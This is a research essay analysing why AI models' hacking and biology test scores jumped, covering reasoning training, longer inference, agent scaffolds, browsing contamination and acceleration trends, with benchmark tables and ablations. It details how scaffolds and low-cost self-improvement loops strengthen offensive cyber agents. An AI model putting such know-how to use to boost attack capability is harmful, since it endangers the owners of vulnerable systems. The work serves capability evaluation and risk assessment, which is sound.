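Extended inference can mean more attempts or a longer attempt, and models without reasoning training can benefit from more attempts. In the American and British institutes' joint test of o1, using ten attempts instead of one raised the Cybench score by 6.5 points for GPT-4o and 10.5 points for o1.

Other kinds of training can also make extra attempts more useful. *Cyber-Zero* (2025) fine-tuned Qwen3-14B on synthetic records of hacking attempts. On one set of challenges, a second attempt raised the fine-tuned model's score from 7.7% to 9.6% and the original model's from 2.0% to 3.0%. The original model gained more in relative terms, and Qwen3 models already have reasoning training, so this is only weak evidence about what reasoning training adds.

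In one long attempt, by contrast, the model has to keep track of what it has tried, recognize when an approach has failed and choose a new one. AISI says weaknesses in these skills stopped earlier models from improving when they were given longer runs. Reasoning training should help with these skills, as o1's gains from longer runs in the joint test suggest.

Newer models also seem to depend less on starting over. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten shorter runs that had the same total budget. On all five tests outside cyber security, the advantage of splitting the budget tended to shrink in later models. On TerminalBench, Claude Opus 4.6 did better with the single long run. They didn't make this comparison for hacking, but TerminalBench, like hacking, requires a model to act through a computer for many steps.

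Reasoning training alone, however, doesn't ensure that a model keeps making progress on longer runs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had this training, yet McFadyen and colleagues found that the model stopped making progress on the 32-step range before using 100 million tokens. AISI dates the change in how well models use very large token budgets to November 2025, more than a year after o1-preview. If reasoning training caused that change, the cause was probably more training or training on longer tasks, rather than the method's introduction in 2024.

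Extended inference is therefore better seen as something that training makes useful than as a separate cause of the jumps in hacking. More tokens would probably have helped GPT-4o little beyond the benefit of repeated attempts. Reasoning training is the most likely source of the ability to use a long run, though the evidence doesn't rule out better pretraining or other training with tools. A tester could narrow this down by running GPT-4.5 on the 32-step range with 100 million tokens and a way to condense its history. If it kept making progress as Opus 4.6 did, reasoning training would account for much less of this ability.

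## Scaffolds and web browsing

A model can use a long run only if software carries out its commands and records the results. This software, called a scaffold, could explain some of the jumps, because testers were improving their scaffolds while developers were improving the models. Web browsing needs separate treatment because a browser can help a model do a task but can also let it find the answers online.

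### What a scaffold adds

A weak scaffold can hide much of a model's ability. In *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*, Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues (2024) started with a scaffold that allowed the model ten commands per challenge. The model could see only its last five commands and up to 500 characters of each result. It often found the flag but ran out of turns before submitting it.

A better scaffold gives the model more tools, a fuller memory and more turns. It may restart the model after a failure, or prompt it to write down a thought before each command. It may also prompt for several possible commands at each step and have a model choose one.

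Choosing among several proposed commands at each step can help a great deal on long tasks. Suppose that half of a model's proposed commands are sound, and that one unsound command ruins a ten-step task. The model then succeeds about 0.1% of the time (0.5¹⁰). If it proposes six commands at each step and always picks a sound one when there is one, each step works 98% of the time and the whole task 85%. No real model chooses that well, so the benefit depends on the model's judgement as well as the scaffold.

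### METR's tests of o1-preview and o1

METR tested OpenAI's first reasoning models in 2024 on multi-step computer tasks, which measure general autonomy rather than hacking. OpenAI reported that, with a basic scaffold, o1-preview did worse than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had no reasoning training. OpenAI's model struggled to use tools and respond to feedback, but it seemed better than publicly available models at planning, writing code in one step and suggesting corrections.

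METR then adapted the scaffold to these strengths. The o1 models gave advice to other models, and the agent chose among several options at each step. With these changes, o1-preview performed about as well as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The changes had smaller and mixed effects on other models.

METR got a similar result with an early version of o1. It seemed to do worse than a public model with the basic scaffold, but it did better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet with an adapted scaffold that chose among six options per step. It also did about as well as people who had two hours per task, according to OpenAI's o1 card.

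In METR's tests, how much a scaffold raised scores depended on the model, so changing the scaffold could change which model scored highest. Training and longer inference can interact in a similar way.

In a made-up example, the adapted scaffold raises o1-preview from 20% to 35% and another model from 35% to 36%. The interaction is the difference between the two gains, 14 points. A tester using only the basic scaffold would judge o1-preview much worse than the other model, even though the two score nearly the same with the adapted scaffold.

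The comparison has some weaknesses. Claude's score came from the basic scaffold in both cases, and for o1, OpenAI doesn't mention trying the changes on other models. The adapted o1-preview agent was also partly a team of models, so its score doesn't reflect o1-preview alone. Writing six options per step also takes several times as many tokens as writing one, so some of o1's improvement came from extended inference.

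METR thought o1 could do more than its tests had shown. It estimated that about 70% of the remaining failures were probably spurious, such as failures to use the tools correctly. It also didn't know which tool format OpenAI had used in training. If an agent succeeds on 40% of tasks, fixing the cause of 70% of its failures would raise its score to at most 82%, since an agent that gets past a tool error may still fail later.

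These results help explain why the biggest hacking gains came months after reasoning training first appeared. The early reasoning models could plan but handled tools badly, and METR's scaffold made up for some of that. OpenAI credits o3's higher hacking scores partly to better tool use. Training had probably replaced some of the work testers previously did to adapt the scaffold.

### Better scaffolds around the same model

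The best way to measure a scaffold's effect is to change the scaffold while keeping the model the same. Google's Project Naptime did this in June 2024 with CyberSecEval 2, a set of small artificial programs that contain security flaws. In Meta's original test, the model received a program's source code and had to give a single answer with no written reasoning. Glazunov and Brand (2024) let models reason and gave them tools for reading and running code, with up to 16 steps per attempt.

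Their scores on the buffer-overflow tests, which involve one common type of memory error, run from 0 to 1 and include partial credit:

| Model | Original prompt, 1 attempt | Original prompt, 20 attempts | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
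| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.99 |

None of these models had reasoning training, yet the scaffold took GPT-4 Turbo from almost nothing to a perfect score. With the original prompt, 20 attempts reached only 0.20, so retrying alone doesn't explain the gain. But the same scaffold barely helped GPT-3.5 Turbo. Glazunov and Brand think a model needs a certain level of ability to benefit from a complex set of tools, because it has to make many correct tool calls in a row.

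However, part of that contrast came from the instructions. The prompt didn't tell models that they had to exploit a flaw, and the smaller models apparently didn't work this out. Adding one sentence to the prompt raised Gemini 1.5 Flash's score over 20 attempts from 0.26 to 0.72.

The scaffold accounted for only part of the reported gain on a second set of tests, which covered more advanced memory errors. Glazunov and Brand report a rise from 0.24, the best score in Meta's paper, to 0.76. But they had also installed a tool that detects crashes more reliably. With one attempt, the tool alone raised GPT-4 Turbo's score from 0.16 to 0.32, and adding the scaffold raised it only to 0.36. With 20 attempts, the scaffold raised the score from 0.42 to 0.76. After the researchers removed an unintended easy solution, the scaffold's gain was smaller, from 0.32 to 0.55.

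Turtayev and colleagues at the research group Palisade got an even larger gain on 85 hacking challenges at high-school level. GPT-4o with the basic scaffold solved 26 when given one attempt at each and 43 when given ten. The researchers then installed more tools, gave the model its full history and had it write a thought before each command. They also allowed 30 turns and added a planning step using o1-preview. This agent solved 81 of the 85 when given five attempts at each.

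They also changed one part of the finished agent at a time:

| Change to the agent | Challenges solved, of 85 |
|---|---|
| None | 81 |
| GPT-4o makes the plan instead of o1-preview | 79 |
| No planning step | 78 |
| 10 turns instead of 30 | 77 |
| No enforced format for commands | 73 |
| GPT-4o-mini issues the commands instead of GPT-4o | 71 |

Replacing the reasoning model with GPT-4o reduced the number of challenges solved by only two, which could easily be chance. Removing the enforced command format reduced it by eight. GPT-4o could therefore solve nearly all of these challenges without help from a reasoning model.

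Reasoning training made a big difference with the poor scaffold. With one attempt per challenge, o1-preview solved 49 challenges and GPT-4o solved 26, probably because o1-preview already reasoned before acting, while GPT-4o needed a scaffold that made it do so. Turtayev and colleagues found that having the model write out its thoughts helped more than anything else they tried. A good scaffold can therefore partly replace reasoning training on easy challenges, whereas in METR's tests the right scaffold allowed the benefits of reasoning training to show.

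The result also suggests that OpenAI underestimated GPT-4o, which solved only 19% of the high-school challenges in OpenAI's own tests. OpenAI and Palisade used different sets of challenges, though, so the scores aren't directly comparable. Contamination may have inflated Palisade's results. When the researchers asked an agent to submit flags without solving the challenges, it got nine right, although seven of those challenges may simply have been very easy. Memorised flags should have helped with the basic scaffold as well, so they probably don't explain most of the rise.

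Results on high-school challenges are weak evidence of how a model will do on the harder tasks where reasoning models later made their largest gains. GPT-4o solved only 27.5% of Cybench in joint tests by the American and British institutes, even with ten attempts per challenge.

Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, asked how much an attacker could improve an agent with very little money and no outside help. They tested Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, an open programming model without reasoning training, on 36 high-school challenges of the same kind. With their starting scaffold, it solved 58% with one attempt at each. Eight hours of computing on one high-end graphics chip, at a cost of less than $36, improved on that baseline by more than 40% in relative terms. That implies a score above 81%, or about eight more challenges solved.

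The gain comes partly from better scaffolding and partly from extra attempts. The most effective method had the model read its last failed attempt and rewrite its own instructions before trying again, which worked better than retrying alone. But an attacker can do this only if the target can be reset. Against a live system that locks accounts or blocks intruders, an attacker may get only one try, and Wei and colleagues found much smaller gains in that case on a small budget.

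They also tried two slower methods. In one, the model repeatedly redesigned its own workflow. This produced better versions, but the results along the way were very erratic. In the other, they trained the model on 33 of its own successful runs. Five passes through these runs improved its results on new challenges. Ten passes made its answers less varied, which lowered its score when it had many attempts. The second method changes the model itself, so it doesn't count as scaffolding.

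Allowing more turns had limits because the agent often got stuck repeating the same command, and its history could outgrow the context window. This supports the view that older models wouldn't have gained much from the very long runs that newer ones can use.

In AISI's 2025 experiment, a better scaffold raised a leading model's success rate on cyber tasks by nearly 10 percentage points, a much smaller gain than in the 2024 studies. Scaffolds had not necessarily become less useful, because the measured gain depends heavily on the scaffold being replaced. AISI spent two weeks improving what was already its best scaffold, while Google and Palisade started with very poor ones.

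BountyBench, a test from Stanford AI Lab, shows why comparisons between finished agents are harder to interpret. It uses 25 real open-source systems whose owners pay for reports of security flaws. Two ready-made programming agents, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Anthropic's Claude Code, scored 32.5% and 57.5% at exploiting flaws but 90% and 87.5% at repairing them. Custom agents built on GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking on were more balanced, at 40% to 67.5% for exploits and 45% to 60% for repairs. The ready-made agents may be better at repair because their scaffolds were designed for programming, but the models may differ too, and the scores don't show how much each contributes.

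### How long a scaffold's advantage lasts

If a newer model with a simple scaffold soon matches an older one with the best scaffold, scaffolding mainly makes progress come sooner. AISI examined this on SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs, by comparing the best agent at each date with the best model in a simple scaffold that alternates between a thought and a command.

Historically, even the newest model in the simple scaffold did not match the previous generation's best agent, though AISI doesn't say how many months a good scaffold's advantage lasted. The gap between the best scaffolds and the simple one was widest in late 2024, when the best scaffolds raised the average success rate by almost 40%. More recent results suggest the gap is narrowing.

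Convergence would mean that models in the simple scaffold had improved faster than the best agents. That would suggest that recent gains came mainly from the models rather than the scaffolds. But AISI warns that the best agents may have had little room left to improve on SWE-bench, or that developers may not have had time to build good scaffolds for the newest models. Programming also isn't hazardous in itself, so the pattern may not hold for hacking.

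The definition of a simple scaffold had changed as well. Writing a thought before each command was Palisade's most important improvement in 2024, yet AISI counts it as part of the bare minimum.

### Browsing in hacking tests

OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) gives the clearest evidence on browsing. With a browser and 12 attempts, deep research solved 92% of high-school hacking challenges (10 points more than without the browser), 91% of collegiate ones (36 points more) and 70% of professional ones (23 points more). The collegiate gain is about as large as the jump from o3-mini to deep research without browsing.

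Most of it came from looking up answers. The challenges were public, and in many runs the model found key steps, or the flag itself, in someone's published solution. OpenAI removed these runs and recalculated the success rate on a single attempt, since some challenges no longer had 12 usable runs:

| Level | With browsing, all runs | With browsing, contaminated runs removed | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
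| High school | 62.9% | 59.1% | 3.8 points |
| Collegiate | 56.8% | 39% | 17.8 points |
| Professional | 29.6% | 17.7% | 11.9 points |

After this correction, the scores with and without browsing differed by less than the margin of error. OpenAI concludes that browsing may not have meaningfully improved the model's hacking ability.

The correction could hide a real benefit, however, because it may remove more runs from easy challenges than from hard ones. Suppose a model succeeds in 80 of 100 attempts at easy challenges and 20 of 100 at hard ones, for an overall score of 50%. If published solutions are available mainly for the easy challenges, a tester might discard 60 of the easy runs and none of the hard ones. The score would then fall to 37%, even if the model's success rate on each challenge stayed the same. Calculating a success rate for each challenge and then averaging those rates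 would reduce this problem, but not for challenges that lost all their runs.

The bias could also go the other way, because a model may search for a published solution mainly when it is stuck. The discarded runs would then include many that it would otherwise have failed. Deciding which runs to discard also takes judgement. In some runs the model came across part of a solution without looking for one, and in others it searched for a solution but found one to a different challenge, which OpenAI says should not count as contamination. Browsing probably added little, but a modest benefit is possible.

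A cleaner test would use new challenges with no published solutions. OpenAI's simulated networks come close. OpenAI built them itself, though it based the larger one on known weaknesses that a model could legitimately read about. It ran o3 and o4-mini on the larger network with and without a browser, and neither model could complete it in either condition, even with hints. Browsing also made no difference to deep research's score on SWE-bench, which was 68% either way.

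Browsing can't explain the main rise in OpenAI's hacking scores, because those tests didn't include it. It could explain a similar rise elsewhere if a tester gave newer models a browser and used public challenges. Real attackers can look up known flaws, so tests that ban browsing may understate the danger to systems with well-documented weaknesses.

### Browsing in biology

Browsing seems to have helped more with biology, where some of OpenAI's tests have never been online:

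| Test | Model | Gain from browsing | Test material public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge | o3 | 7 points | No |
| Tacit knowledge | Deep research | 4 points | No |
| Tacit knowledge | o4-mini | None | No |
| WMDP, biology | Deep research | 3 points | Yes |
| BioLP-Bench | Deep research | 2 points | Yes |
| ProtocolQA, written answers | Deep research | 1 point | In multiple-choice form |

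The gains from browsing were largest on the private tacit-knowledge test, which suggests that models weren't mostly finding the answers, since that should have helped most on the public tests. Deep research also did better with browsing on SecureBio's private virology questions. OpenAI says the model found useful information but had no access to solutions. Biology questions often depend on published facts that the model lacks, so a search can help even when the question itself is new.

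The gains are still small, and some may be due to chance. Questions about tacit knowledge concern things that people seldom write down. OpenAI designed some of these questions so that an outsider would have to track down the people who wrote a paper to find the answer.

Browsing also came too late to explain the first gains in biology. Without a browser, OpenAI's o1 beat GPT-4o by 8 to 18 points on laboratory questions. On the virology questions, a version of deep research without safety training scored 62% with browsing, only about 3 points more than o1. Browsing could account for a larger share of the small improvements after o1, particularly o3's gain on tacit knowledge.

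Short questions may understate how much browsing helps, because some tasks are almost impossible without it. In one of AISI's tests, an agent must design a plasmid, a circular piece of DNA used in genetic engineering, which requires DNA sequences from online databases. By late 2025, agents could find the sequences even when the instructions didn't name them. Access to information was no longer the main obstacle, but agents still struggled to produce a complete design, partly because they joined the sequences in the wrong order.

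A browser gives any model access to the same pages, but the skill of using them can come from the same kind of training that improved the models' reasoning. OpenAI used reinforcement learning on research tasks to teach its deep research system to search, click through pages and combine what it found. It rewarded answers that matched a known solution or met a set of written criteria.

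## Whether progress sped up when reasoning models arrived

Individual models may differ in more than their reasoning training, so it also helps to look at when progress sped up. If reasoning training caused the jumps, progress should have sped up around September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview, and not before. Scores might jump once, because new models have an advantage older ones lacked. They might also keep rising faster afterwards, because developers add more reasoning training each year.

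### Epoch AI's test

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examines whether progress sped up on four measures. The broadest is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The others are METR's time horizon at 50% success, an index of mathematics tests, and WeirdML V2, a coding test.

The researchers fitted eight curves to each measure. One was a straight line through all the models, and another gave reasoning and non-reasoning models separate lines. The rest allowed a break at some date or curved upwards at various speeds. A more flexible curve can always fit past data better, so the researchers judged each one on data they had not used to fit it. They fitted it to the earliest models, checked its predictions for the next six months, added the next model and repeated the process.

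On three of the four measures, separate lines for reasoning models and other models did best overall. Reasoning models started higher and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. The conclusion held for four ways of preparing the data.

This is better evidence that progress sped up than that it sped up suddenly. Several of the smoothly accelerating curves also predicted well on any single measure, and smooth acceleration doesn't require a new cause in September 2024. Epoch AI also cautions that its label "reasoning" covers several changes that arrived within a few months of each other: more computing power at inference, heavier use of reinforcement learning, and models that write out reasoning tokens.

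WeirdML V2 showed no break. It gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, so a model can't benefit much from longer runs. That fits the view that reasoning training helps most when a model can work for longer. But WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a real break.

### A break that came too early

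In a later analysis using data from September 2026, Epoch AI found that the best ECI score rose by 14 points a year for reasoning models and by 6 for non-reasoning models. The two trend lines were already 4.7 points apart when o1-preview came out, which is about nine months of progress at the slower rate.

An older analysis by Epoch AI, with data up to December 2025, fits poorly with the common-cause claim. It also found that the pace of progress had nearly doubled, but it dated the change to 8 April 2024, five months before the release of o1-preview. The entire 90% confidence interval, from March 2023 to 19 August 2024, falls before that release.

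The method partly explains why the estimated break falls in April 2024 rather than September. The researchers required the slow line and the fast line to meet at the break, which rules out a sudden jump. If there was a jump in September, the fit can only account for it by starting the fast line earlier. The lines from the 2026 analysis show how large this shift could be. They are 4.7 points apart in September 2024, and the gap shrinks by about 7.8 points for each year further back, so they cross about seven months earlier, in February. A break in April is therefore compatible with a jump in September.

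Models without reasoning training also seem to have improved faster in 2024. In the 2026 data, their best score rose only from 126.2 to 127.6 between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024. By late September, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro had reached 132.7, a rate of about 11 points a year. Choosing the endpoints after seeing the data exaggerates the contrast, and GPT-4's score is uncertain by 4 or 5 points in either direction. Still, some of the acceleration probably came from something other than the reasoning training that OpenAI introduced with o1. Developers may have had better training data, or may already have been using some reinforcement learning on checkable problems without announcing it.

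### Each developer's own jump

Developers adopted reasoning training at different times, which allows a stronger test than looking for one date. If the training matters, each company's scores should jump when that company adopts it. The scores in Epoch AI's data make a rough version of this test possible:

| Developer | Before | After | Change in ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o, August 2024 (129.1) | o1-preview, September 2024 (135.8) | +6.7 |
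| DeepSeek | V3, December 2024 (133.1) | R1, January 2025 (139.7) | +6.6 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 (134.3) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 (141.8) | +7.5 |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash, December 2024 (135.2) | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, January 2025 (136.2) | +1.0 |

Three of the four companies gained about as much as non-reasoning models usually gained in a year. OpenAI and DeepSeek did so within about five weeks. Anthropic's gain is less impressive because the company had also gained 4.3 points in the previous four months without reasoning training. Google's first reasoning model barely improved on its predecessor, though Gemini 2.5 Pro, released less than two months after Gemini 2.0 Pro, scored 9 points higher than that model.

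I put more weight on this pattern than on the date of any one break, because a single event in the industry could not easily cause jumps in different months. But the pattern combines the effects of training and extended inference, because the index uses scores from reasoning models thinking at length. The index also measures general ability, mostly on tasks unlike hacking.

The first reasoning models stood out much less on METR's tasks, which are closer to hacking. In the METR figures that Epoch AI used, o1-preview had a time horizon of 22 minutes, while the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had no reasoning training, reached 30. DeepSeek's horizon rose from 18 minutes for V3 to 27 for R1, but the confidence intervals overlap heavily. The break in METR's series still falls in October 2024, when progress became about 40% faster.

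Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had thought that a large increase in reinforcement learning might produce much bigger jumps, and was struck by how gradual the change had been. METR's horizon had historically doubled about every 210 days, then about every 185 days in 2024 and every 135 in 2025.

Changing the tasks can shift these rates considerably. When METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) revised the task set, the estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. Errors in the estimates of how long the tasks take people seem to matter less. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that allowing for these errors changed doubling times by less than 10%.

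### Time horizons for hacking

AISI measures hacking directly with time horizons, the length of cyber task that the best models complete 80% of the time. In February 2026, it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Its November 2025 estimate of the doubling time had been 8 months. The newer rate amounts to 5.9-fold growth in a year, compared with 2.8-fold at the older one.

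The 8-month and 4.7-month figures are two estimates made three months apart, and they don't show the rates before and after reasoning models arrived. AISI doesn't say which period the 8-month figure covers. The 4.7-month trend starts when reasoning models appeared, so it includes no earlier progress to compare against. That trend is fairly stable, since leaving out any one model gives a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

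Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, worked with ten professional security experts to produce a longer series, which The Decoder reports in *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The firm found that horizons had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024. The 9.8-month figure includes the recent fast years, so growth before 2024 must have been slower than that.

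That is the clearest sign that progress in hacking sped up, but the faster period starts up to eight months before o1-preview. An earlier research note, *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity*, found a doubling time of about 5 months across five years of models. If that rate held throughout, progress in hacking didn't speed up when reasoning models arrived.

The Lyptus result is probably more reliable. *Extending cyber task horizons* (Peters, 2025) lists the limitations of the earlier note, also by Peters, including that each model had only one attempt per task. The two series also give very different horizons at 50% success: 6 minutes for the best models in June 2025, and about three hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, both released in February 2026. Together, they would imply that the horizon doubled about every seven weeks, which suggests that they measured different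 things.

### The second speed-up

Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both from April 2026, did much better than even the 4.7-month trend predicted. AISI can't tell whether they are exceptions or the start of a faster trend. It also can't measure precisely how far above the trend they are, because its longest task takes an expert 12 hours and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. METR has a similar problem with software tasks. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

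The improvement in hacking still looks real. On Epoch AI's index of cyber benchmarks, GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of one to five months. Mythos Preview was seven months ahead, with an interval of three to 13 months.

No similar break appears in general ability. In Epoch AI's September data, GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.7 when the trend predicted 160.1, and Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 when it predicted 161.9. Fable 5 is a useful case because it shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, which is slightly better at hacking than Mythos Preview. A model far ahead of the trend in hacking was therefore almost exactly on it in general. (The comparison is a little generous to the trend, since Epoch AI used both models to fit the line.)

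A single cause from 2024 could produce this pattern if developers kept expanding it and increasingly applied it to long tasks with tools. The growth of pretraining in 2026 could also explain the pattern, although better pretraining would probably raise general scores too.

Two companies reached similar results within weeks of each other, so a secret method at one company is a less likely explanation. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) cites AISI's tests on expert-level cyber tasks, in which the second developer's model scored 71.4% and Mythos Preview scored 68.6%. AISI and Anthropic both suggested that hacking skill may be a by-product of more general gains.

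A speed-up from reasoning training should arguably fade as reinforcement learning takes up more of a developer's training compute. Increasing reinforcement learning tenfold raises total compute by only 9% if it starts at 1% of the total, but makes the total 5.5 times as large if it starts at half. *METR time horizons now 10x year* therefore predicts a return to slower progress in 2026 or 2027, when reinforcement learning makes up a sizeable share of spending.

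Progress in hacking showed no sign of slowing by December 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every attempt at Zero Energy, a simulated network that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra later solved in every completed run. The median time fell from 42.6 hours with GPT-6 Astra to 15.4 hours with GPT-6.2 Astra, and the median cost fell from $429 to $168 (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). AISI describes a rapid advance since April. These results don't provide a new doubling time, because AISI calculates its time horizons from a separate set of narrower tasks.

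AI systems may also be speeding up AI research itself. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a METR study of Anthropic. The study estimates that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI's contribution to research probably accounts for most of the increase. Anthropic's public models fit the lower part of that range. They gained about 13 ECI points a year from Claude 3 Opus to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and about 18 a year from Sonnet 4.5 to Claude Opus 5 in July 2026.

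But outsiders can't check the explanation. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Even if METR is right, reasoning training could be an indirect cause, since the models now helping with the research are reasoning models.

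### Biology

There is much less evidence about timing for biology. None of Epoch AI's four measures covers it, and laboratory tests have no obvious equivalent of a time horizon. The Virology Capabilities Test is probably the closest thing to a usable series. Scores on it rose by 10 points in the six months between the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3, then by 8 points in the year between o3 and GPT-5.5.

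That could be a one-off jump followed by slower progress, but only one of those scores comes from a model without reasoning training, so there is no earlier trend to compare with. Ranking the models against human experts adds two earlier models, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o. This doesn't help much, because a ranking can't go above the 100th percentile and the later of the two models did worse. AISI's dates show that models passed experts on some biology tests before o1, but not how fast they were improving at the time.

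### Tasks that suit the training

Most of the measures that show faster progress cover programming and mathematics. As Epoch AI points out, developers have deliberately targeted these areas, and a program can check the answers. Progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to check.

This may make the acceleration look more general than it is, but it also fits the theory. If reasoning training is the cause, progress should speed up most on tasks with checkable answers, and so more clearly in hacking than in laboratory advice. However, ordinary practice on test-like problems, for example by imitation, would produce much the same pattern.

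Progress on benchmarks may also overstate progress on real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with figures OpenAI and Google published about their internal work. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolation implied. Real work is messier than benchmarks, and its results are often harder to check.

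AISI could run a better test of whether hacking ability improved faster once reasoning models arrived, because its records cover models from before and after o1-preview under the same token limit. It could plot reasoning and non-reasoning models separately, as Epoch AI did, and check whether each developer's hacking scores jumped when that developer adopted reasoning training.
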